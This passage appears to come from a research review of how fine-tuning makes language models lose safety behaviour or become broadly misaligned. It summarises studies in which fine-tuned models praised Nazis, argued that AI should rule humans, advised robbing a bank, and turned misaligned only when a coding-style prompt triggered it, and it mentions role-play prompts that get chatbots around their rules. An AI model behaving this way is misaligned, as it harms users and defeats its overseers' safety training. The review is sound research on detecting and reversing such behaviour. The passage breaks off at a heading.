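Narrow training may be fragile for another reason. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports an experiment on Pythia-70M in which researchers varied how much pretraining text they mixed into finetuning, and then trained the model on pretraining text alone. They split the change in finetuning loss at each step into two terms:

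ΔL ≈ g·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

The first term, in which g is the gradient of the finetuning loss, is positive when the new step conflicts with the earlier finetuning. The second, in which H is the matrix of second derivatives, measures curvature. The curvature term mattered more when the finetuning data was more concentrated, and the loss was especially sharp along the path the model took back. Because the loss rose so steeply, later training could erase finetuned behaviour even without conflicting gradients or any pull toward the model's earlier training.

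### Faster re-alignment on re-exposure

The derivation also predicts that safety training works faster the second time, as *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports. Two models can have the same alignment score but different distributions among their aligned outputs. Say that each gives aligned outputs 10 per cent of the time, that their non-aligned outputs are spread over ten tokens, and that the safety data always use one particular token. In a model new to the data, aligned outputs are spread evenly over ten tokens, so the driving force is 0.1. In a model that has trained on the data before, that token might still make up 90 per cent of the aligned outputs, giving a driving force of 0.9. Adding the rebound forces gives totals of 0.18 and 0.91, so the second model improves about five times as fast. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect.

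To test this, they trained models on safe answers for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its original value. When they repeated the safety training, the models that had first trained on safe answers for longer became safe again faster. The same held for favourable and hostile film reviews, and for emergent misalignment. A model whose misalignment seemed to have disappeared after benign finetuning could regain it within a few steps of further training on bad advice.

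The first stage of training also had a lasting effect on the models' probabilities. In one run, a Gemma model gave the tokens of the safe answers a typical probability of 25 per cent before any safety training. This probability was 32 per cent after 128 steps of safety training and a reversal, and 35 per cent after 1,024 steps and a reversal. The rise from 25 to 32 is hard to interpret, because training on unsafe answers to the same prompts may have contributed to it. The rise from 32 to 35 is better evidence of a lasting effect, since both models went through a reversal. The figures for emergent misalignment followed the same trend less regularly.

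These traces matter for Ji and colleagues' account because Ji and colleagues themselves use compression to measure whether a model has returned to its starting point. By that measure, models whose behaviour was back to normal had not fully returned, and their remaining distance from the starting point depended on a short, late stage of training. A pull toward pretraining might still exist, but it does not explain these traces.

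### What unrelated data should do

The accounts are hardest to tell apart when the new data train the model toward the old behaviour or its opposite, as in most of these experiments. Their predictions differ much more when the data resemble neither. The table also includes the curvature argument of Springer and colleagues, which involves no pull toward earlier training.

| Account | What determines the movement | Effect of unrelated data on safety |
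|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Relative amounts of earlier data | Return toward pretraining, stronger after more pretraining |
| Poppi and Lukas | A direction from the training history | Early movement along that direction, whatever the task |
| Huang and colleagues | Errors on the new data and how far they carry over to harmful requests | Gain, loss or no change |
| Springer and colleagues | Curvature of the new task's loss | Damage, but not necessarily a return to old behaviour |

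The last two rows describe effects that experiments could distinguish from a pull. In Springer and colleagues' theory, a step in either direction along a sensitive axis does equal harm. A model damaged this way might answer harmful requests, but it might also produce nonsense or refuse in strange ways. Awasthi and colleagues prove that finetuning on a few examples must change a model's other outputs by at least a certain amount if those outputs depend on the same directions in the weights as the examples do. They bound the squared change, so their result gives the minimum size of the change but not its direction.

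Results from finetuning on harmless data count against a universal pull toward earlier training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Qwen 3 4B gave fewer harmful responses after harmless finetuning, and finetuning GPT-4o on synthetic stories revived almost no memorised text. A disrupted route from recognising harm to refusing would be enough to explain the collapse of refusals that Guo and colleagues found, without any pull.

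### Whether "pull" names a cause

A finetuned model does not drift back toward its earlier state on its own, because its weights change only with further training. Each basic gradient step depends only on the current weights and the new data, so earlier training can influence the step only through what it left in the weights. A pull toward pretraining therefore needs to be explained in terms of those weights. Otherwise, saying that the pull caused a model to revert only restates that the model reverted.

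A pull toward earlier training would be a cause if a model's history predicted its movement better than its present behaviour and the new data do. Rehearsal priming comes close to showing this, since models with the same score but different histories learned at different speeds. But the stage they returned to so readily was a recent one of finetuning, and they returned to it only when they trained on its data again. A direct test would use two models that behave alike but have opposite pasts, one trained from harmful to safe and the other from safe to harmful and partway back. Both would then be finetuned on the same unfamiliar, unrelated data, and there would be evidence of a real pull if each moved toward its own past.

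The equations of Huang and colleagues cannot show whether finetuned models are pulled back toward pretraining. Huang and colleagues assume that K stays roughly constant, so that the effect of one example on another is much the same throughout training. They cite evidence for this in full finetuning on limited data, but state that it does not hold for pretraining. Their theory can therefore describe a return to the state before a recent stage of finetuning, but cannot explain why pretraining in particular would have a lasting influence. Even during finetuning, K can change if harmless inputs begin to activate internal features that only harmful ones activated before. Forces calculated at the start of training would then no longer predict where the model ends up.

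## Is emergent misalignment lost alignment or a new disposition?

The models that Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Emergent Misalignment* gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals is harmless until someone asks it for something harmful. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked about things other than code, the finetuned model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should rule over people.

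One explanation of emergent misalignment is that finetuning undid the model's alignment training and revived behaviour which that training had suppressed, as with the return of memorised books. The other is that finetuning gave the model a disposition it had not shown before, perhaps by strengthening a general trait it had learned in pretraining.

### How often the answers turned bad

The best-known results come from eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. The finetuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these 20 per cent of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley, Tan and colleagues chose these questions after seeing the results, because the questions had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is a better estimate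 of how far the effect spreads.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The gap between the two copies was 2.38 points in GPT-4o. The table gives the gap for every open model in which at least one of two training runs produced a significant result.

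| Model | Weights | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion weights, showed no significant gap. This is some evidence against the idea that insecure code merely removes alignment, because small models lose their refusals very easily. For example, Llama 3.1 8B lost many of its refusals when Guo and colleagues finetuned it with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples, but Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no gap in the same model after LoRA finetuning on 5,400 examples of code.

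The comparison is imperfect because subtracting the secure-code copy's score removes any damage that all finetuning causes. Small models can also become misaligned when finetuned on other data. Reckless medical advice affected all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it, though that advice is much closer to their test questions than code is.

### The same code for a security class

Betley, Tan and colleagues used several control datasets to find out which part of the training was responsible for the effect. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the original insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, so learning to write insecure code cannot be enough to cause broad misalignment. The effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

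Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that the educational control can also produce misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on it again showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but when the same questions were wrapped in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. In GPT-4o, the educational data had hardly any effect even with the note (0.3 per cent). A legitimate reason for the code therefore prevents most of the misalignment, but not always all of it.

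### The case for erosion

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that the harmful behaviour is not new. On this account, finetuning on insecure code erodes what instruction tuning added until the pretrained model's behaviour returns. A replication posted on the Alignment Forum, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, takes a similar view and informally compares the lost controls to a superego.

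Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model and one further trained on insecure code. The first test measured how probable each model found an answer in which an assistant wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The probability was low for the instruction-tuned model and much higher for the other two, which gave similar results. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model strongly favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions more widely, including over words such as "control" and "erase".

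Both explanations predict this. A model with a new disposition to give harmful answers must also assign them a higher probability, whatever the pretrained model does. The sentence is plausible under the pretrained model because that model predicts text by all sorts of writers, so many harmless sentences that no assistant would write should be plausible under it too. If finetuning on insecure code had returned the model to its pretrained behaviour, the finetuned model should resemble the pretrained one on those sentences as well.

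Giordani's main evidence comes from the models' internal states. At each layer, Giordani subtracted the pretrained model's average state while processing insecure code from the instruction-tuned model's to get an "alignment direction". Along this direction, the model trained on insecure code matched the instruction-tuned model in the early layers, then moved toward the pretrained model in the deeper layers.

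A finetuned model can move back toward the pretrained model along one direction, however, without getting closer to it overall. Suppose that the pretrained model's state is (0, 0), the instruction-tuned model's is (10, 0) and the finetuned model's is (6, 8). Along the first axis, the finetuned model has gone 40 per cent of the way back. But it has also moved 8 units in a new direction, so its distance from the pretrained model is still √(6² + 8²) = 10. The measurements also used insecure code, which the finetuned model had just learned to write, instead of the ordinary questions on which it misbehaved. Giordani did not include a model trained on secure code, which might have moved the same way.

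Another test compared the gradients that the instruction-tuned model would receive from the original insecure code and from the educational version. The gradients often pointed in perpendicular or opposite directions, although the replies in the two datasets were the same. Giordani takes this as a sign that the original data push against alignment. However, the gradients were mean-centred before they were compared, and if the mean covered both datasets, centring alone would make them point in opposite directions. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

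Giordani also found that instruction tuning had changed the model's final states in a similar direction for insecure code and for toxic replies. This helps explain how training on one could affect the other, but the finding doesn't show whether finetuning undid the earlier change or added a different one. The shared direction may also have little to do with safety, since there was no comparison on harmless text.

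Better evidence for some erosion comes from finetuning on benign data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people. Ordinary finetuning damage therefore probably explains part of the effect in some models, but it can't explain why training on insecure code has a different effect from training on secure code.

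### Which answers turn bad

If finetuning uncovers the pretrained model, the finetuned and pretrained models should give harmful answers to the same questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen models finetuned on several narrow datasets. They scored the harmlessness of each model's answers and compared the scores with the pretrained model's, question by question. On 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 general ones, the average correlation was 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation. The typical score differed significantly from the pretrained model's in all seven comparisons on harmful topics and in three of five on general ones.

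Even the correlation of 0.30 may not reflect inherited behaviour, because some questions tend to draw harmful answers from any model. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the finetuned models with a pretrained model from another family, which would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions. But the correlation may also understate the resemblance, because the pretrained model used to measure it followed instructions poorly and received the questions in a different format.

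They also tested whether they could predict which answers would turn bad from the model's internal states before finetuning. For each question, they took the internal state a, computed (a·d)² for 150 random directions d, and used these values to predict the harmlessness score after finetuning. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fit.

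This was true whether the states came from the pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one. A state carries information about a question's topic and wording, so the result may only mean that answers to some kinds of question are easier to corrupt. It does not show that the harmful answers were already present in the model. Zhang and colleagues note that if the earlier model alone determined which answers were spoiled, every narrow dataset would spoil the same ones, and this did not happen.

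How close a prompt is to the finetuning data seems to matter more. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the instruction-tuned model before any harmful finetuning to measure how far its internal state for each of 822 prompts lay from its average state for the finetuning prompts. After finetuning, prompts closer to the finetuning data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before finetuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts harm, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and chose the layer that worked best. Still, if finetuning only eroded alignment, harm should appear wherever the pretrained model behaved worst, and there is no obvious reason for it to be centred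 on the finetuning data.

### Models with no alignment to lose

A more direct test is to remove the safety training first. Betley, Tan and colleagues tested models finetuned to comply with harmful requests, often called jailbroken models. These models no longer refused but did not become broadly misaligned, so the researchers concluded that emergent misalignment is different from unlearning to refuse.

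A defender of the erosion view could reply that refusal is only one part of alignment, and that training on insecure code removes the rest. Studies also use "misalignment" for different things. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that removing refusals about one subject, such as cybersecurity, lowered refusals about others, and calls this emergent misalignment. It measured only refusals, so its models may be closer to the jailbroken controls than to those trained on insecure code.

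Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. Before finetuning, it gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, mainly in a few narrow areas such as advice to vulnerable users. After finetuning on incorrect advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. So the finetuning can't have made it misaligned by undoing refusal training. But this model had still been trained to be a helpful assistant, so it had some good behaviour to lose.

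Pretrained models have not had even that training. Betley, Tan and colleagues finetuned such models on the same code but varied the labels that marked who was speaking:

| Training data | Code written by "Assistant" | Code written by "User_2" |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 58.2% misaligned | 5.6% misaligned |
| Secure code | 2.6% misaligned | 1.6% misaligned |

The pretrained models trained on secure code gave very few harmful answers. If models gave such answers by default without alignment, these models should have given many too. Lost alignment also makes the effect of the labels hard to explain, because the code was the same in both columns. Models apparently learned something about the "Assistant" character, which they already knew from pretraining, and then played that character when answering other questions.

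This makes a new disposition the better explanation for these models, though they probably learned its components in pretraining. Pretraining text contains both helpful and malicious assistants, and finetuning on a few thousand examples can determine which kind the model acts like.

However, the effect is inconsistent in pretrained models. Wen, Wu and colleagues (*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, 2026) used the same insecure code to finetune copies of OLMo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. None of the copies had had alignment training, so the differences must come from what each had learned about text. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the internal representations linking insecure code to bad behaviour break and recover during pretraining.

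Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to support erosion more. The chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed about twice as large a gap as its pretrained version, and across all their models, those that started out better aligned fell further (correlation −0.60). They interpret this as erosion, but warn that it may reflect a general sensitivity to finetuning. The same pattern would also appear if finetuning gave every model much the same disposition. If two models both ended at 4, one that started at 9 would have fallen five points and one that started at 6 only two.

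### Old names for birds

A similar spread can happen when the new behaviour has nothing to do with safety. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant used obsolete 19th-century names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it lived in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and answered 38 when asked how many states the US has.

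Nobody had trained GPT-4.1 to stop saying that there are 38 states. Removing its instruction tuning would bring back the usual mixture of pretraining text, which is mostly modern, and not the 19th century in particular. This holds even though instruction tuning had presumably made the model speak as a modern assistant, and so had arguably suppressed older voices in general. Another dataset, in which the model used the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, made it act as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. The finetuning data determined which voice came out, which a single gate over the pretrained model could not do.

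Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain this as an approximate form of Bayesian inference. Each way of behaving is a hypothesis H about who the assistant is, and finetuning favours hypotheses according to

P(H | data) ∝ P(data | H) × P(H)

Suppose a 19th-century speaker would give an archaic bird name half the time and a modern assistant only once in a hundred. Each archaic name then multiplies the odds of the 19th-century speaker over the modern assistant by 50, and five of them multiply the odds by over 300 million.

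A third hypothesis is that the assistant is old-fashioned only about birds. It fits the examples as well as the general hypothesis does, so more bird names cannot change the odds between them. Odds of 100 to 1 would still be 100 to 1 after 208 examples. The choice therefore depends on the prior P(H), and pretraining text contains many people from the 19th century but probably none who are old-fashioned only when naming birds. The researchers present this explanation as speculation after the fact, and they have no general method for predicting what a new dataset will do.

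The same reasoning fits the educational control. A malicious assistant might often add a security flaw to someone's program without mentioning it, but an honest one seldom would. Both would supply flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, so the educational examples barely change the relative odds of the two.

The bird-name experiment shows only that narrow training can bring out a broad disposition that no earlier stage had specifically targeted. Harmful behaviour is different because alignment training did target it. In an experiment closer to that case, the researchers trained the model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or enough to identify him, yet the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. Learning these facts gave the model no practice in doing anything that its alignment training forbade, so it is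 hard to see how the facts could have worn that training away.

### Good behaviour returns just as quickly

Wang and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples in total, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise suggests that the data used to reverse narrow misalignment need not match the data that caused it.

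A little evidence of good intentions quickly restored the helpful assistant, which suggests that the internal features behind its good behaviour had survived finetuning on insecure code. This counts against the strong form of the erosion account, in which finetuning erases what the model learned in alignment training. It is compatible with a weaker form, in which finetuning only blocks access to it.

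Wang and colleagues did not compare their model with one that had never been aligned, so their result does not establish that the model recovered its earlier alignment training. The closest comparison is with the pretrained models that Betley, Tan and colleagues trained on secure code, which behaved well as assistants despite having no alignment training to recover. Those models saw far more than the 140 examples Wang and colleagues used, so we cannot calculate how many examples, if any, prior alignment saved. But the features that survived may have come from pretraining, as Arditi and colleagues found for the direction behind refusals.

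The recovered models also kept part of what they had learned. Those retrained on health advice were more likely to write insecure code than those retrained on secure code, so the broad hostility had gone but some of the narrow habit of writing insecure code remained. After 180 steps, some kinds of misaligned answer had not returned to their original rate. Huang and colleagues found that apparently cured models can become misaligned again within a few steps, which also fits the view that both dispositions stay available and brief training changes which one the model expresses.

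Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt could sometimes bring back misaligned behaviour without further training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, a format similar to the original coding tasks, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time. That rate is small, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

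Mixing the two kinds of data, instead of using them in turn, made the contrast much larger. A GPT-4o model trained on nine parts insecure code to one part harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of the time with the coding prompt. The model had not lost its good behaviour, since the same weights still produced it when the prompt did not look like code.

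## What carries misalignment from one domain to all the others

A model finetuned on bad medical advice can start giving harmful answers about money or politics, so something inside it must connect these subjects. Researchers have looked for the connection in the traits a model can represent, the way training fits the examples, and the fixed text that surrounds every question.

### A feature for toxic characters

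Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the states in GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after finetuning on bad advice, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

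The most powerful of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, activates most strongly in pretraining text on speech by morally dubious characters. It also activates when users tell a chatbot to play a character to get around its rules. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to such characters, which the model learned in pretraining. Finetuning on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because this helps the model fit the data, but the same character also makes the model give bad answers to other questions. After this finetuning, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

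Tests with different shares of bad finetuning data support this explanation. The feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers on the test. Such answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. The rise in activity therefore can't simply be a by-product of writing harmful answers.

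However, the feature does not control all bad behaviour. Steering with it made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Different finetuning datasets also led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one feature.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. They chose about 30 candidates per model, mostly by their descriptions, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after finetuning on bad advice. Strengthening features picked at random from those most changed by finetuning almost never caused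 misalignment.

But the features that finetuning changed most were not the ones that worked best for steering. In two of the models, subtracting the strongest feature also did not consistently remove misalignment across finetuning domains. A feature that can cause misalignment is therefore not always the one through which finetuning caused it.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. Many were about villains, domination and abuse. Finetuning on these documents mostly made the models incoherent, but finetuning on machine-written questions and answers based on them made up to 10.4 per cent of answers misaligned. Questions and answers based on random documents made 4.0 per cent misaligned in the same model. The researchers suggest that the model may have already learned about villains in pretraining, so finetuning only has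 to connect the villain to the assistant's role. The machine-written style could also be responsible, since the experiment changed both the style and the format.

### A subspace that existed before finetuning

Wang and colleagues found their features by looking at what finetuning had changed. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead chose what to study before any harmful finetuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose internal states have 5,120 dimensions, the same response twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference between the model's internal states came from the description of the speaker.

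Nadaf repeated this in four domains and kept the four main directions of difference in each, which together span a subspace. The subspaces for different domains had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008. That random baseline is very low, and subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.80). But 82 per cent of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, which is a more useful result because it means the persona subspace does not just represent a reckless tone.

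Ordinary finetuning on bad advice made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned. Nadaf then intervened on the subspace in three ways:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from internal states throughout finetuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the original model, without finetuning | Up to 45.4% | 0% with a random direction added |
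| Remove the subspace from the gradient throughout finetuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with an unfiltered gradient |

The second result shows that the original model can already behave badly in many domains if something activates the subspace. The first suggests that the model needs the subspace to become misaligned. But with the subspace removed, the model also stopped giving the bad medical advice it was finetuned on, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. A model that has not learned to give bad medical advice has no such behaviour to generalise to other subjects, so the experiment does not show that the subspace connects the domains.

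Nadaf also removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, but this eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. The finetuned model may have had other ways to express the misalignment, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

The subspace's origin is also uncertain. Nadaf extracted it from an instruction-tuned model, so it existed before the harmful finetuning but may not have come from pretraining. Alignment training, which teaches a model what a careful assistant is like, might have created or sharpened it.

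### Why blocking the gradient changed nothing

Removing the same subspace from the gradient had no effect. This is puzzling at first, because if finetuning makes a model misaligned by activating a subspace, preventing the weights from changing along it should help.

The explanation may be that the original weights already write to it. Let P be the projection that keeps only the part of a state inside the subspace, and let W be a weight matrix that adds its output to the residual stream. Before finetuning, the matrix receives an input a and writes PWa to the subspace. Filtering the gradient ensures that the change ΔW has no output there, so PΔW = 0. But finetuning also changes earlier layers, which alters the input to a + Δa. The matrix now writes

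P(W + ΔW)(a + Δa) = PWa + PWΔa

The last term is new, but it comes entirely from the original weights. Suppose W multiplies some input by five and writes the result to the subspace, and that this input is zero before finetuning. If changes in earlier layers raise the input to 0.6, W writes 3 to the subspace even though those weights haven't changed. Removing the subspace from the internal states stops this contribution from reaching later layers.

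If this is what happened, finetuning could trigger an existing route to misalignment without having to build one. In that case, engineers also cannot rule out that a model uses a harmful direction just by checking that no weight change points along it. But the model might instead have become misaligned through another direction. Measuring the subspace's activity in the model trained with the filtered gradient would distinguish these possibilities.

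Some of the difference between the two results could also come from which weights were trained. The runs that removed the subspace from internal states trained seven kinds of weight matrix, while the gradient runs trained only two. Each kind of run had its own control, so the individual results are still valid.

Removing a subspace also differs from steering against it. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during finetuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They suggest that training compensated for the steering. Steering subtracts a fixed amount, which training can offset by strengthening the direction, whereas a projection removes the direction however strong it becomes.

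### How far the machinery is shared

Some of the shared mechanism can be traced to particular parts of a model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) finetuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each moved the original model's states toward misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

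They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial model and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports model. Replacing random heads in the same layers made little difference. The test used only nine questions, and three copies of one model are more likely to share components than three unrelated models. Even so, separate narrow datasets had changed some of the same components, and those components affected answers on other subjects.

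All three datasets consisted of advice, so the similarity may not extend to other formats. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several finetuned copies of Olmo 3.1 32B. The medical and financial directions were similar (average cosine similarity 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost perpendicular (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3 per cent.

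In other models, Li and colleagues found that bad advice caused much less misalignment when they rewrote it as code with the same content. No single direction can therefore explain every case. This is compatible with Nadaf's shared subspace, which included code, because Nadaf measured how the original model represents different speakers. A model can have a general representation of reckless speakers even if finetuning uses it more with some datasets than with others.

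### Why training finds the general solution

The existence of a general trait doesn't explain why training should strengthen it. A model could learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tested whether such a narrow solution is possible. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not produce one, so they added a penalty to the loss:

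L = L(bad medical advice) + λD

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and finetuned models' predictions on other subjects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is zero when the predictions match and grows as they diverge. With this penalty, the models learned to give bad medical advice while answering general questions normally. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post on the same work, reports that the models became generally misaligned when training continued without the penalty.

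The general solution was more efficient: it achieved a lower loss for a change of the same size. It was also more stable, since small disturbances raised the loss less. Efficiency matters because a gradient step moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the fit. Suppose that moving one weight by 1 unit improves the fit by 3 because it strengthens a general trait, while moving another by 1 unit improves it by only 1 because it affects medical answers alone. The first weight then moves three times as far and contributes nine times as much improvement. The model becomes generally misaligned although nothing in the data rewards misalignment outside medicine.

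Soligo and colleagues found that the general change also affected predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one. They suggest that pretraining makes such general concepts easy to use, but they ran no pretraining experiments. They also have not tested whether their measures predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset. Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow dataset and found no strong case in which a model fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

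The link between narrow and general misalignment is also surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models on unsafe advice and compared the rate of unsafe answers inside and outside the training domain. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(outside rate) = α + βΦ⁻¹(inside rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. For a given pair of domains, different models, learning rates and amounts of training mostly fell near the same line. Weight decay and low-rank adapters barely changed its slope β. These settings reduced the spread of misalignment mainly by making the model learn less of the narrow behaviour.

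The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained different layers. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home-repair advice, β was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. With α = −1 in both cases, an increase in the inside rate from 50 to 84 per cent would raise the outside rate from 16 to 36 per cent with the steeper slope, but only to 26 per cent with the shallower one.

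This fits the idea that finetuning recruits general features, because Vetter and colleagues found the harmful features in the middle layers, and changes to the last layers cannot affect the states in the middle ones for a given text. But excessive flattery spread almost completely to other domains whichever layers the researchers trained. Flattery may be so general that a model has no narrow version of it to learn.

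### A bias stored before the question

A bias could also reach every question through text that all questions share. Chat software adds a prefix to each user's question, usually containing a default system prompt and a marker that opens the user's turn. Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, propose that finetuning ties bad behaviour to this prefix, so the behaviour also appears when the model answers unrelated questions.

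Tokens in these models receive information only from earlier tokens, so the internal states for the prefix, the text before the question, are the same whatever question follows. At each layer, every token produces a key and a value, which the model caches. The keys determine how much of each value reaches later tokens. If finetuning changes the prefix's keys and values, it can therefore influence the answer to every question.

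Zhao and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad financial advice, then replaced the cached keys and values for the prefix with the original model's. They left the question, the finetuned weights and the rest of the cache unchanged. Another model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. On general questions, the average score rose from 40.8 to 90.4 in Llama and from 39.7 to 86.5 in Qwen. Replacing the entries for an equal number of question tokens raised the scores less.

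This is good evidence that much of the bias reached the answers through the prefix. But Llama's answers to financial questions improved too, from 22.8 to 70.0, so the replacement removed much of the narrow behaviour along with the general misalignment. A training experiment separates the two better. Zhao and colleagues finetuned Llama on bad legal advice while penalising changes to the prefix's keys and values. The model scored 85.6 on general questions, compared with 47.5 after ordinary finetuning, but only 27.7 on legal questions, compared with 13.3. It had still learned to give bad legal advice, which Nadaf's experiment could not show for the domains it tested.

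Tokens outside the prefix may also carry misalignment. In Qwen3 8B, replacing the entries for the tokens between the question and the answer restored alignment, but replacing the prefix entries did not. When the researchers removed the whole prefix from Llama's training, misalignment still spread, and these later tokens seemed to carry it instead. They took the replacement entries from an empty question so that the original model's response to the actual question could not supply the answer.

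The prefix can also carry behaviour that has little to do with a malicious character, such as giving short answers. After Llama learned to answer factual questions with a single name or term, its answers to general questions averaged 17 words. Restoring the prefix entries raised the average to 253 words, while answers to the factual questions stayed short. A persona may explain why training on bad advice leads to broadly harmful answers, but behaviour can spread widely without one.

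### Traces on unrelated text

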